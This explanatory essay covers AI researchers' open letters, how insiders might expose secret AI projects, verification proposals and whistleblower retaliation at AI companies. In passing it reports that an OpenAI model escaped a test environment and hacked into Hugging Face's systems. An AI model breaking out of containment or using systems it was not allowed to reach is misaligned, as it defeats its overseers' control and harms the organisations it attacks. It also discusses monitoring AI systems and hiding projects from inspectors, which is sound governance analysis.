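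In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from technology, published an open letter calling on all AI laboratories to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed, but no leading company paused. Huxiu's *AI行业超千人联名请愿，请求美国政府建立AI发展速度调控机制* (2026), an article on a Chinese business news site, attributes the letter's failure partly to the fact that it came from outside the leading companies.

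*Pacing the Frontier*, published on 28 July 2026, has 1,171 signatures from employees of AI companies, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. Their only request was that the US government support an international effort to develop the tools needed to deliberately slow automated AI research. They said competition makes it hard for any company or country to slow down alone.

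Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the petition, but they could do so without changing their work, because it asked the government to prepare for a possible slowdown later and did not demand that the companies stop anything. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, objected to centralised control on the day the petition was released, and other critics suspected that leading companies wanted regulation to protect their position. The tools the petition calls for would take time to build, so its practical effect is still unknown.

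AI staff have had more success with narrower demands on their own employers. *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) reports that OpenAI president Greg Brockman dropped plans to give another $25 million to a pro-AI political group that some researchers had criticised. The best researchers are so scarce that companies have offered them pay packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars, and they could easily find work elsewhere.

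Not every employee has this bargaining power. OpenAI dismissed three employees in October 2026 for allegedly mishandling sensitive information. The 2024 "Right to Warn" letter had already asked AI companies to stop retaliating against critics.

### The statement on Anthropic

The Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, organised *The MisAnthropic Statement*, which appeared on 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading. The signers accused Anthropic of racing to be first to build self-improving AI while warning that it could escape human control. They also accused the company of weakening its safety pledges and lobbying for rules that served its own interests, and concluded that it was "not a safe AI company".

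The signers came from groups that usually disagree. According to *‘Not a safe AI company’* (Constantin, 2026), they included safety researchers, advocates of open-source AI and accelerationists, who want to build AI as fast as possible. Some had a commercial interest, such as a co-founder of the rival company xAI. *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reported more than 1,000 signatures by 24 November.

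The share sale went ahead and raised more than $81 billion. An Anthropic spokesperson told Nolan (2026, *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*) that the company wanted to start a "race to the top on safety" and remained true to its vision of AI that puts safety and people at the centre.

The signers neither named a project for Anthropic to cancel nor threatened to withhold anything. Many were philosophers, lawyers, mathematicians or writers, whose cooperation the company does not need to build its models. The statement could affect Anthropic mainly by changing the minds of investors, recruits or politicians. Most large investors had probably decided whether to invest by the day before trading began, and any effect on recruitment or politics could take years to appear.

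### What the successful letters have in common

| Case | Signatures | Demand | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| KAIST boycott, April 2018 | 56 | Promise not to develop autonomous weapons without meaningful human control | KAIST promised; the centre continued |
| Google staff on Maven, spring 2018 | Over 4,000 | Leave Maven; never build warfare technology | Google did not renew the contract; it kept a weapons pledge until 2025 |
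| Paper on predicting criminality, June 2020 | Over 1,000 | Withdraw the paper | Springer did not publish it, but said it had already rejected it |
| GPT-4chan, June 2022 | About 360 | None; condemned the deployment | Hugging Face had already blocked access |
| Call for a pause, March 2023 | Over 30,000 | Six-month pause in training the most powerful models | No leading company paused |
| Zurich experiment on Reddit, April 2025 | No single letter | Do not publish the results | The team did not publish, but the experiment was over |
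| Google staff on classified work, spring 2026 | About 1,000 | Refuse classified military work | Google kept the deal |
| *Pacing the Frontier*, July 2026 | 1,171 | US support for tools to slow automated AI research | Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed it; result still open |
| *The MisAnthropic Statement*, November 2026 | Over 1,000 | Reject Anthropic's "attempt to amass power" | The share sale went ahead |

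The number of signatures does not predict the result. The 56 people who threatened to boycott KAIST got what they asked for, but the more than 30,000 who signed a letter calling for a pause did not.

The KAIST boycott and the Maven letter are the clearest successes. In both cases, the signers addressed an organisation that could act alone and needed their cooperation, and they asked for something it could give up without great loss. The 2026 letter at Google also had a named target, but the company depended less on its staff and had more to lose by agreeing. The 2023 letter had no single target, its signers had little leverage over the laboratories, and the laboratories would have lost a great deal by pausing.

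Two successes are too few to prove that these conditions matter, especially since anyone can find a pattern after seeing the results. But the conditions follow from how threats work, and they may explain why letters rarely stop the most harmful projects. Conceding is usually easy for a target that cares little about the project or can promise something without changing its plans, but an organisation determined to build a weapon will not give it up because fifty professors refuse to visit.

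Collective refusal works best when the signers are hard to replace and enough of them will refuse. Seven refusals will badly delay a job that only ten people in the world can do, but will hardly matter if ten thousand can do it. Someone also has to check whether the target keeps any promise it makes, and be ready to renew the refusal if it doesn't.

### The letters nobody hears about

These examples are the ones that drew attention, so they can't show how often letters succeed. Suppose researchers send 100 letters and 10 work. If journalists report all 10 successes and only 10 of the 90 failures, readers will hear of 20 letters and conclude that half of letters work, when only one in ten does.

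Public records can also understate how often objections stop projects. A laboratory that drops a project after a private complaint has no reason to announce it, and the person who complained may have promised not to discuss it. Hsu suggested that the KAIST boycott would make many universities think twice about similar work. If it did, some of its main effects can't be counted, because they are projects that never began.

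These cases are also a selected sample, because people can only write letters about projects they know of. In several cases, the people responsible had announced the project themselves. KAIST and Hanwha held an opening ceremony, Harrisburg University issued a press release, Kilcher posted a video about GPT-4chan, and the Zurich team informed the moderators. Letters help persuade someone with the power to act, but they do little to uncover projects whose organisers keep quiet.

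### Can a letter succeed years later?

A letter that fails at first can still change what researchers or governments consider acceptable. Bengio told Hsu that a boycott is worth trying even if it doesn't always work, because its most important side effect is educating people, governments and organisations.

An open letter from 2015 probably made the 2018 boycott threat against KAIST easier to organise and harder to dismiss as the opinion of a few activists. Thousands of AI researchers had signed the 2015 letter, which called for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons beyond "meaningful human control". No ban followed. Russell, who normally has misgivings about boycotts, supported the one against KAIST because researchers had already shown broad agreement on the issue. The boycott letter repeated the standard of "meaningful human control", and Shin adopted it in the pledge.

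The effect on international law is less clear. The UN began formal discussions on autonomous weapons in November 2017, and 22 countries supported a ban by the following April. But governments had first met at the UN to discuss these weapons in 2014, before the researchers' letter. Decisions in the talks also required consensus, which let a minority of states block a treaty that most wanted to pursue.

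The petition *Pacing the Frontier* shows that company leaders now publicly support having a way to slow down. The 2023 pause letter may have contributed by making the idea more respectable, but AI had also become far more capable by 2026. According to Huxiu, an OpenAI model broke out of a test environment and hacked into Hugging Face's systems a week before the petition. The incident could have persuaded many signers even without the earlier letter.

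The link between staff pressure and state law is more direct. Curi reports that OpenAI supported a transparency bill in Illinois and, at the last minute, a bill on independent auditing in California. Employees say they helped turn the company away from resisting regulation. An OpenAI spokesperson acknowledged the internal debate but said the company's policy positions ultimately depend on what it sees in its own technology. Executives also had other reasons to change course, including a growing political backlash against AI.

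Campaigners probably gain more from a change in the law than from a company's promise. Google's management could drop the weapons pledge by editing the company's principles, but a company that wants to escape a law has to persuade legislators to repeal it, or break it and risk a penalty.

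## Would anyone report a secret project?

Researchers can't write an open letter about a project they have never heard of. Outsiders might discover a secret project through physical evidence or a gap in the published literature, or someone working on it might report it. AI research can be very hard to see from outside in its early stages, so discovery depends heavily on insiders.

### What outsiders could detect

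A secret nuclear weapons programme needs large plants and unusual materials, whereas AI research often needs only a few specialised chips. Scher's estimate that about half of the innovations behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 needed fewer than eight H100s comes from Barnett (2025). *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* catalogues 36 innovations used to train the two models and estimates, from the original papers, how much hardware each took to develop. The Transformer, the design behind most modern language models, was developed on one machine with eight older chips, which together had less than a tenth of the speed of a single H100.

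The true requirements may be higher, because Barnett counted only the experiments that researchers described in their papers. The totals leave out failed attempts and many later tests at larger scale. They also leave out closed models from companies such as OpenAI and Google, whose innovations may need more hardware. The hardware used for a typical innovation also roughly doubled each year, and if that continues, the median will reach about 1,000 H100s by 2028. A hidden team with eight chips could still make discoveries, but probably a shrinking share of the important ones.

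A team also has to find out whether its ideas work at full scale, since many that succeed in small experiments fail in large ones. Scher suggests that a covert group might develop its methods on a small hidden cluster, then train its main model in a large data centre that inspectors already monitor. Inspectors could check the training code there for unfamiliar methods. This would not catch a group with its own large hidden data centre, which Scher considers the hardest problem.

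### How many people would know?

Scher roughly estimates that there are tens of thousands of relevant researchers. The number could be in the thousands if it includes only technical staff at the leading companies, or in the tens of millions if it includes every software engineer and everyone who works for an AI chip company.

Any one project would involve far fewer people. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) counted the contributors developers listed for three well-known models: 287 for OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 for Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 for Google DeepMind's Gemini. These lists probably omit many people who would notice something, such as the staff who build and maintain the data centres.

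Suppose that a project has *n* insiders, and that each has a probability *p* of reporting it at some point. If they decide independently, the chance that all of them stay silent is (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself *n* times. The chance of at least one report is therefore:

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If *p* is 0.1%, a project with 50 insiders has about a 5% chance of at least one report. With 1,000 insiders, the chance is 63%. A team the size of GPT-4's would have a 25% chance, and one the size of Gemini's 71%. Large projects are hard to keep secret even if almost everyone is discreet, but a small one may well go unreported. A project that needs only a few chips may also need only a few people, so it can be hard to detect through either its chips or its insiders.

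The same numbers affect how much anyone can learn when nobody reports a project. Suppose a government thinks there is a 10% chance that a rival has a secret project, and nobody reports one. The government should lower its estimate to about 4% if such a project would have had 1,000 insiders, but only to about 9.5% if it would have had 50.

Silence also means little if speaking up is dangerous. *Suspicious conspiracy theories* discusses the philosopher Charles Pigden's idea of "defectibility". A conspiracy is defectible if its members would lose little and gain a lot by revealing it. If nobody reveals a supposed conspiracy of this kind, that is a reason to doubt that it exists, but silence is much weaker evidence when members would probably go to prison for talking.

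### How often do insiders talk?

The 0.1% above is only an example. In *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, Grimes (2016) tried to estimate a real rate from three scandals: PRISM, the US National Security Agency (NSA) internet surveillance programme that Edward Snowden revealed in 2013; the Tuskegee study, in which US health officials withheld effective treatment from Black men with syphilis; and misleading forensic work at the FBI.

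For each case, Grimes took the number of people involved and the years before exposure, and assumed that the chance of exposure had reached at least 50% by then. The lowest resulting rate was about 0.0004% per person per year, for PRISM, and the highest was about 0.025%, for the FBI. Over ten years, those rates come to about 0.004% and 0.25% per person, so the 0.1% in the example falls between them. The table applies the simple formula to a ten-year project.

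| Chance that each insider reports within ten years | 50 insiders | 1,000 insiders | 30,000 insiders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.004% (Grimes's lowest rate) | 0.2% | 4% | 71% |
| 0.1% (the example) | 5% | 63% | Over 99.9% |
| 0.25% (Grimes's highest rate) | 12% | 91% | Over 99.9% |

For a project with 1,000 insiders, the answer could be almost anything. Grimes's rates are also open to serious objections. Hagen (2022), in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?*, points out that all three of Grimes's cases were exposed. The sample can't include conspiracies that stayed secret, so it probably overstates how likely people are to talk. Grimes acknowledged this possible bias but thought that his other, cautious assumptions more than offset it.

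The main cautious assumption was the number of insiders. For PRISM, Grimes used the NSA's entire staff of 30,000. Robbins (2017), in *The maths of the paper disproving conspiracy theories don't add up*, thought the true number could have been in the hundreds or even the tens. If only 300 people knew, the estimated rate would be 100 times higher. The two errors bias the estimate in opposite directions, and there is no good way to tell which is larger.

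Hagen also discusses the philosopher M Dentith's objection that the people who exposed these scandals were not conspirators. Frederic Whitehurst, for example, worked in the FBI's laboratory and reported other people's misconduct. Hagen replies that Whitehurst and the others were still insiders at their institutions. That seems right, and it is encouraging for monitoring, because a person can discover a harmful project at work without joining it. But it means the relevant group is everyone in a position to find out, which is even harder to count than the conspirators.

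Robbins found a mathematical error too. Grimes's graphs showed the total chance of exposure falling as conspirators died, which is impossible because an exposed secret stays exposed. Robbins thought the mistake made little difference to the main conclusions, and Grimes used a corrected formula in a later paper, *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories*. The original formula also never allows more than one expected leak a year, which matters only for huge groups. Even if everyone on Earth knew a secret, the formula's chance of exposure would take three years to reach 95%.

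The three cases also show that speaking up may achieve nothing for years. Whitehurst wrote several hundred letters to superiors between 1992 and 1997. The Tuskegee researchers published their work in medical journals, where any doctor could have read it. Peter Buxtun, the health official who exposed the study in 1972, went to the press after managers failed to take the matter seriously.

### Vetting, divided knowledge and loyalty

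The formula assumes that insiders are interchangeable and that each decides separately whether to report. The organisers of a secret project will try to make both assumptions false.

The organisers can start by choosing people who are unlikely to talk. If vetting cuts each person's chance of reporting from 0.1% to 0.01%, the chance of a report from 1,000 insiders drops from 63% to about 10%. The organisers can also divide the work so that most people never learn its purpose. If only 20 of the 1,000 understand what the project is for, the chance of an informed report is about 2%, even without vetting.

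Shared loyalty can make a report less likely even if the average chance that an insider reports stays the same. Suppose that in nine projects out of ten, everyone believes in the cause and nobody would ever report it. In the tenth, morale has collapsed and each person has a 1% chance of reporting. The average is still 0.1% per person. But if each project has 1,000 insiders, the chance that any given project is reported is now only about 10%, because the tenth is almost certain to be reported and the other nine never will be. Adding more loyal people to those nine would not change this.

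Colleagues on an AI project often share a reason for keeping quiet. They may all believe that a rival country will build the same system first, or that their own team is the most responsible one. If one person comes to doubt that reason, others may too, but outsiders can't count on there being even one doubter just because the team is large.

### The Soviet biological weapons programme

The Soviet Union ran a very large secret bioweapons programme for many years. It joined the Biological Weapons Convention, the 1972 treaty banning such weapons, while expanding the programme to use genetic engineering. Issues in Science and Technology's *Bioweapons from Russia* describes five military facilities and nearly 50 other institutes and plants that worked under civilian cover. Many belonged to Biopreparat, an agency created in 1974 that employed at least 30,000 people and supposedly made medical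 products.

Western governments were suspicious well before anyone defected. In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military facility in Sverdlovsk, and at least 68 people died. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and the programme continued for another decade. Its full scale became clear only after Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain in October 1989. Kanatjan Alibekov, Biopreparat's deputy director, followed in 1992 and confirmed Pasechnik's account.

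The organisers had used all three methods of keeping people quiet. Institutes gave ordinary staff a civilian cover story and did enough civilian work to make it believable. They told some of the better-informed employees that the research was for defence. At Vector, a virus institute with a staff of 4,200, only 30 people had clearance to know that it was developing weapons. The KGB, the Soviet security service, had two departments in each institute and controlled documents and communications there. The KGB also told scientists that the United States had its own secret programme, so they could think of their work as patriotic. Some Biopreparat scientists later said that nobody had told them about the treaty.

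These figures allow a rough check on Grimes's rates. If all 30,000 employees were insiders, one defection in the 15 years after 1974 corresponds to about 0.0002% per person per year, half of Grimes's lowest rate. If only 0.7% of them knew the purpose, as at Vector, there were about 210 insiders, and the rate was about 0.03%, slightly above Grimes's highest. The same history therefore fits both ends of the range, depending on who counts as an insider. (The second figure is probably too high, because many scientists without the clearance must have guessed.)

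The two defectors were also unusually senior. Zilinskas (2016) explains in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* that nearly everything outsiders know comes from Biopreparat's scientists and administrators. Some defected, and others stayed in Russia and talked after the Soviet Union collapsed. But even Biopreparat's managers did not have access to the highest-level decisions, and they learned some of what they knew from military scientists in relaxed moments. The military officials who ran the programme have never spoken about it except to deny that it existed or that it was offensive, and the documents are still secret.

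Pasechnik's report did not end the programme quickly. The American and British governments confronted Soviet leaders in May 1990 and tried to settle the matter privately, but Soviet officials denied everything. Foreign inspectors made their first visits in 1991, and Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, ordered an end to the offensive programme in April 1992, two and a half years after Pasechnik had defected. By then the Soviet Union no longer existed, so the report may have been only part of the reason.

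### The missing fission papers

Outsiders can sometimes infer a secret project from what researchers stop publishing. In 1940 the Soviet physicists Georgy Flerov and Konstantin Petrzhak discovered that uranium atoms occasionally split on their own. Early in 1942 Flerov, then serving in the air force, visited a university library in Voronezh to see how physicists abroad had responded. He found no response in American journals, which had almost stopped publishing on nuclear fission.

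Fission had been one of the most exciting subjects in physics only two years earlier, so when American papers on it stopped appearing, Flerov concluded that the Americans had made their research secret because they were trying to build a bomb. He was right, and in April 1942 he wrote to Stalin to urge that the Soviet Union build one too. Physicists in the United States had begun to withhold fission papers voluntarily in 1940, to keep the results from Germany, and the government later took over the work. A specialist in another country could tell from the missing papers that the subject was important.

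Flerov's letter was probably not decisive, because Soviet spies had already reported on British bomb research in 1941. It also did nothing to restrain the American project. Flerov used the discovery to argue for a rival bomb, and anyone who finds evidence of a secret AI project today might react the same way.

Looking for researchers who have stopped publishing would be a less reliable way to detect a secret project in AI. Fission research was a small field with a few famous scientists, and its papers suddenly stopped appearing. AI companies already keep many methods secret for commercial reasons, and researchers often stop publishing when they join one. If 1,000 specialists stopped publishing in a year and 10 of them had joined a secret project, an investigator who suspected all 1,000 would be wrong about 99% of them. A careful organiser could also let staff keep publishing harmless papers,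 much as Soviet institutes did some civilian work as cover.

A sudden stop in publishing could still be useful alongside other evidence. If twenty experts on the same unusual method stopped publishing within a few months and moved to the same city, it would be reasonable to ask where they were working.

### What verification proposals ask of insiders

Several researchers have studied how governments could check that others are obeying an agreement to limit AI development. Most of the technical methods need years of work, but governments could start almost immediately to encourage people to report violations.

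Scher proposes secure and anonymous channels for reporting secret projects, financial rewards, and asylum for whistleblowers and their families. Protecting families could be especially important, because a government that can't reach a defector may still be able to punish relatives left behind. Scher also wants world leaders to declare publicly that joining a covert project is a serious offence, even if a superior orders it. This could weaken the belief that silence is a patriotic duty.

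A secure website is not enough for someone whose employer has put cameras in the office or tampered with their computer. Baker and colleagues therefore suggest that employees regularly visit a nearby building that the inspectors control. All visits would be the same length, so that a whistleblower would not stand out. Some suppliers have around 100,000 employees, so inspectors would have to concentrate on the most relevant staff. They would also need to check that the employer had not sent impostors, for instance by looking at visitors' publications and testing their expertise.

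These meetings could help even if employees didn't know that their project was breaking the rules. An inspector could ask engineers to check what their employer had declared about their own work. An engineer who had trained a model on 10,000 chips might see that the company had declared only 2,000. Dividing knowledge among employees would then do less to hide the project, because inspectors could compare answers from people who were not allowed to talk to each other. To protect trade secrets, both sides would agree in advance on what the inspectors could ask.

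Arms control offers a precedent, since inspectors under the Chemical Weapons Convention have the right to interview staff at the facilities they visit. But interviews can produce false information. Zilinskas recounts that German intelligence officers in the Second World War learned a lot about biological weapons research by questioning Soviet prisoners who had worked in military facilities. Much of the information was useful, but some was wrong. Prisoners of war are not typical interviewees, but employees who fear their own government may also say what they think is safest.

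Scher also suggests that organisations regularly submit statements that no banned research is under way, each signed by at least five employees from different divisions. This would be cheap, but Scher doubts that it would work against a highly competent violator, which could have five loyal employees sign a false statement.

Specialist communities could help expose a secret project. A state trying to defeat monitoring devices built into AI chips would probably need experts in hardware security, the study of how to attack and protect physical computer equipment. One academic told Baker and colleagues that there were only 100 to 200 such researchers in the United States, and that the few groups doing very good work on attacks knew each other. Inspectors might be able to give most of the leading researchers a chance to report being approached by a secret project.

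Attempts to hide a project can also create new witnesses. For example, a government might build a data centre underwater to hide it from satellites. It would then probably have to hire one of the few companies that have built one, and someone there might talk.

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, judge whistleblower programmes and interviews likely to be effective, but Baker and colleagues describe the effectiveness of both as unclear, because it depends on how many accomplices there are and how loyal they are. The Soviet case supports the more cautious view. The best protections also require the state under inspection to let its employees attend the meetings. Without an agreement, foreign governments can offer asylum and a way to make contact, but an insider still has to reach them.

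### Reading the literature

Verification proposals give published research a smaller role. The International Atomic Energy Agency's reading of scientific papers is a useful model, but Scher expects the approach to work mainly against rule-breakers who aren't hiding. For example, some researchers who oppose the ban might continue the banned work and publish their results or organise events. An agency could find them with the kinds of searches outsiders already use to study surveillance research.

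Baker and colleagues treat public information as a supplement to other methods because a determined state could avoid producing any. They also note that even the nuclear agency has often learned of violations from national intelligence services. Reading papers is better suited to helping inspectors decide where to look and whom to interview. It can show which institutions have the necessary skills, who works with whom, and which research groups have recently stopped publishing.

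### When AI systems do the research

All of these proposals assume that a secret project needs many people. If AI systems take over much of the research, as Scher expects, that may no longer be true by the time an international agreement takes effect. In the earlier example, if automation cut the number of insiders from 1,000 to 50, the chance of a report would fall from 63% to 5%.

Some human witnesses would probably remain even if AI replaced the researchers, who are the people most likely to understand the danger. Baker and colleagues expect that people might still lead the organisation, supervise the AI systems, and build and maintain the data centres. But leaders are likely to be among the most committed members of a project, and an electrician may not know what the computers are doing.

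Developers could try to make the AI systems themselves report violations. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring that all automated AI engineers be trained to refuse to help with a violation and to try to report it. The organisers of a secret project could remove this behaviour or never add it, but each person who helped them do so would be another potential whistleblower. Scher and Thiergart think that developers could probably make current systems refuse to violate international agreements after a few years of research and substantial effort, but that this may be extremely difficult for much more capable systems.

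Copies of an AI system have the same training, so if one fails to recognise a violation, the others probably will too. Applying the formula for independent human insiders to a thousand copies would therefore badly overstate the chance of a report. The true chance might be closer to that for a single witness. Copies can also share a mistaken suspicion, which could produce a thousand reports about a harmless project.

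Even an AI system that tried to report a secret project would need a way to contact someone outside it. The project's organisers control its computers, so they can disconnect them from the internet, read whatever the system writes and erase its records. A human researcher has chances to report after going home in the evening and may one day travel abroad, but an AI system on an isolated computer can only refuse to do the work, and its operators can then replace it with one that will do it.

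## What happens to people who report, and what protects them?

How often insiders report a dangerous project depends partly on what they expect to happen to them. Someone who speaks up at a leading AI company can lose a very well-paid job, unvested shares (shares the employee does not yet own) and friends in a field where many people know each other. The AI industry has a short record of such cases, so the best numbers come from outside it.

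### Thirty well-known whistleblowers

Data on whistleblowers is scarce, partly because many report anonymously and the agencies they report to keep their names confidential. For *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, Beri and Baker (2026) therefore drew 30 cases at random from two public lists of notable whistleblowers. The Government Accountability Project, a US organisation that supports whistleblowers, keeps one list, and the other is on Wikipedia. The cases date from 1978 to 2020 and cover 15 industries. Beri and Baker spent between an hour and a half and three hours researching each case, mostly using interviews and newspaper reports.

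At least 27 of the 30 were insiders, and roughly four in five of those were executives or mid-level employees. Most suffered for reporting:

| What happened to the whistleblower | Share of the 30 cases |
|---|---|
| Retaliation of any kind | 57–67% |
| Harassment | 27–37% |
| Unjust dismissal | 20–30% |
| Death threats | 13–23% |
| Harm to career | 43–57% |
| Little or no effect on career | 23–40% |
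| Benefit to career | 17–30% |

The lower figure in each row includes only the clear cases, and the upper figure also includes uncertain ones. So 17 people definitely faced retaliation and three more may have. Four definitely received death threats, including three who worked for private companies.

Half of the whistleblowers first reported to someone inside their organisation, but by their last report at least 83% had gone to an outsider. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* describes the same sequence. Its author, a journalist, has worked with many whistleblowers, including on Edward Snowden's documents, and almost all of them had tried an official channel before they approached the media. An employer that wants to keep a dispute private therefore often gets a chance to deal with it first.

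Beri and Baker also looked for what had discouraged people from reporting. At least 43% had feared retaliation, 47% had risked losing social standing, and 40% had doubted that anyone would act on the report. These people reported anyway, so such worries are probably stronger among those who didn't. A law against retaliation would help with the fear of retaliation but do little about the doubt that anyone would act.

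### How common is retaliation?

As with open letters, the best-known cases can mislead, because retaliation helps make a case famous. Suppose 1,000 people report wrongdoing and 200 of them face retaliation. If journalists write about 10% of those 200 but only 2% of the other 800, readers will hear of 20 cases with retaliation and 16 without. Retaliation will then appear in 56% of the known cases, about the same as in Beri and Baker's sample, although the true rate is 20%.

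Other biases work in the opposite direction. The lists contain only people whose reports succeeded, so they omit anyone whose employer frightened them into silence after a first complaint. The sample is also small. Even if the lists were representative, 17 cases out of 30 would be compatible with a true rate from about 39% to 73%.

Surveys of ordinary employees don't depend on famous cases. In 2010 the US Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears appeals from federal employees, surveyed civil servants about wrongdoing at work. Among those who had reported wrongdoing and believed that others knew, about a third said they had faced reprisals or threats. The Ethics & Compliance Initiative, an American association, found that 44% of US employees who reported misconduct in 2017 said they had faced retaliation, compared with 79% in 2020. Employers are unlikely to have become that much more vindictive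 in three years. The surveys rely on respondents' own views of what counts as retaliation, and they include slights such as a manager's coldness as well as dismissals.

The risk seems higher when a report seriously threatens the employer. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2010) examined major frauds at large American companies and found that 82% of the employees named as whistleblowers had lost their jobs, resigned under pressure or had their duties changed significantly. Reporting that a leading AI company is endangering the public is probably more like these cases than like reporting a false expense claim.

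### Google and Timnit Gebru

In the best-known early case in AI, Timnit Gebru and Google disagree even about whether she was dismissed. Gebru co-led Google's AI ethics team and had co-written a paper on the risks of large language models, including bias and energy use. In November 2020, managers asked her to withdraw the paper or remove the Google employees' names from it. She set conditions, such as learning who had criticised the paper internally, and offered to agree on a leaving date if Google refused them.

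Google refused and said it was accepting Gebru's resignation, effective immediately. Gebru said she had not resigned and that Google had fired her. Jeff Dean, then head of Google's AI research, told staff that the team had submitted the paper for internal review too late and that the paper ignored relevant research. Google also objected to an email Gebru had sent colleagues criticising the company's diversity efforts.

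In February 2021 Google dismissed the team's other leader, Margaret Mitchell, who had been searching company messages for evidence of how Google had treated Gebru. Google said she had moved confidential documents outside its systems. Employees need documents to prove that a company retaliated against a colleague, but they can be dismissed for collecting them.

A company can also weaken its critics without firing anyone. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* describes a pattern in which executives gradually lose interest in an ethics or safety team and cut its funding. When members complain in public, the company dissolves the team and announces that its work is now everyone's responsibility. The members could not easily show that this was a punishment, because companies often reorganise.

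### OpenAI's exit agreements and the "Right to Warn"

Companies can also use money to keep departing employees silent. When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, the company asked him to promise never to disparage it. He refused to sign, which put nearly $2 million of his vested shares at risk, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised for the clause and said the company had never taken back anyone's vested shares. OpenAI dropped the clause after press coverage.

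If Altman was right that OpenAI never carried out the threat, a count of retaliation at the company would include no cases from this episode. But the threat could have silenced people without being carried out, and nobody knows how many signed the agreement and then kept a concern to themselves.

In June 2024 Kokotajlo and 12 others published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". VentureBeat's *More OpenAI researchers slam company on safety* counts 11 signers who were current or former OpenAI employees and two with ties to Google DeepMind. Six signers withheld their names, including everyone still employed at OpenAI.

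The signers asked AI companies to accept four principles. Companies should not use agreements or the threat of lost shares to stop criticism about risks. They should set up an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent organisation. They should let current and former staff speak openly about risks, as long as staff protect trade secrets. Under the fourth principle, which went furthest, companies should not retaliate against people who publicly share confidential information "after other processes have failed" (Axios, *OpenAI insiders' call*, 2024).

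OpenAI replied that it was proud of its safety record, that it agreed rigorous debate was crucial, and that it already had an anonymous hotline. It published a whistleblowing policy that October.

Two months before the letter, OpenAI fired two safety researchers, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, for allegedly leaking information, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI fires two AI safety researchers for alleged leaks*. Aschenbrenner later said the alleged leak was a safety planning document that he had sent to three outside researchers for comment after removing anything sensitive. He also said his memo warning the board about weak security had already annoyed OpenAI. The blogger thezvi pointed out in *OpenAI #8* that this account is only "according to Leopold". OpenAI has denied firing him over his security concerns.

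### The OpenAI dismissals of 2026

In January 2026 OpenAI fired a senior safety executive who had objected to a planned "adult mode" for ChatGPT and raised concerns about children's safety. Sayidali and colleagues write that the firing came within weeks of the objections. OpenAI said the firing was unrelated to the objections and was for sexual discrimination against a male employee. The executive denies the discrimination allegation.

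Another dispute arose after AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. OpenAI asked METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, to investigate independently. Around the start of October, OpenAI fired three members of its safety staff: Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni, and Jasmine Wang, a programme manager. Korbak and Balesni had both worked on OpenAI's own investigation, and Korbak was METR's technical contact.

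OpenAI's public statements were brief. It said the three safety researchers had violated clear policies on handling sensitive information, and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). It told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct and several violations, but it did not list them (*Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, 2026).

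The three gave more detail about what OpenAI had told them. Korbak said the stated reason, given only verbally, was how Korbak had communicated with METR, and replied that "talking to METR was my job". Wang said OpenAI cited access to an executive's email, but that the company had granted that access for recruiting and then failed to remove it when asked. According to *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, 2026), Wang opened an email by accident and reported it within minutes, and OpenAI told Balesni that it had lost trust because Balesni talked too much to outside safety organisations. Balesni had been negotiating with other companies on a commitment to keep AI systems' reasoning open to monitoring.

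Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026) later reported that OpenAI suspected the three of leaking model designs to an outside expert. According to Constantin's *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (2026), the company reportedly checked their personal phones and found that they had set messages to disappear in Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then at the nonprofit Redwood Research. All three deny giving confidential information to anyone outside the company.

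The disappearing messages make the case harder to settle. An employee planning a leak would have reason to use them, but so would a cautious person whose job involves discussing security. Without the messages, neither OpenAI nor the researchers can show what was in them or whether they were harmless.

On 29 October, twenty Democratic members of the House of Representatives asked OpenAI what the three had shared, with whom and why that justified dismissal. They also asked the company to promise not to fire people who share safety information. Citing *The New York Times*, they wrote that two employees had warned executives months before the Hugging Face break-in that OpenAI was not monitoring its newest models properly during testing. By this account, the executives had a correct warning and could have acted on it, but answered that the tests had to move quickly so that the models could ship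 on time.

### Why retaliation is hard to prove

Being fired soon after reporting a concern is, on its own, weak evidence of retaliation. If a company dismisses 2% of its staff for misconduct each year and 300 employees raise safety concerns, about six of them will be dismissed within a year even if the company never punishes anyone for reporting. All six could claim retaliation, and some may sincerely believe it.

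A critic who is fired for a genuine rule violation may still have been fired for the criticism. Large companies have many rules about information, and busy people break some of them. If half the staff have broken a rule, thorough searches of critics' phones and files will find grounds for dismissal about half the time. It therefore matters whether the company also searched employees who had raised no concerns, and whether it fired them for the same offence. Only the company has the records that would show this, and it may have a legitimate reason to withhold them, such as other employees' privacy.

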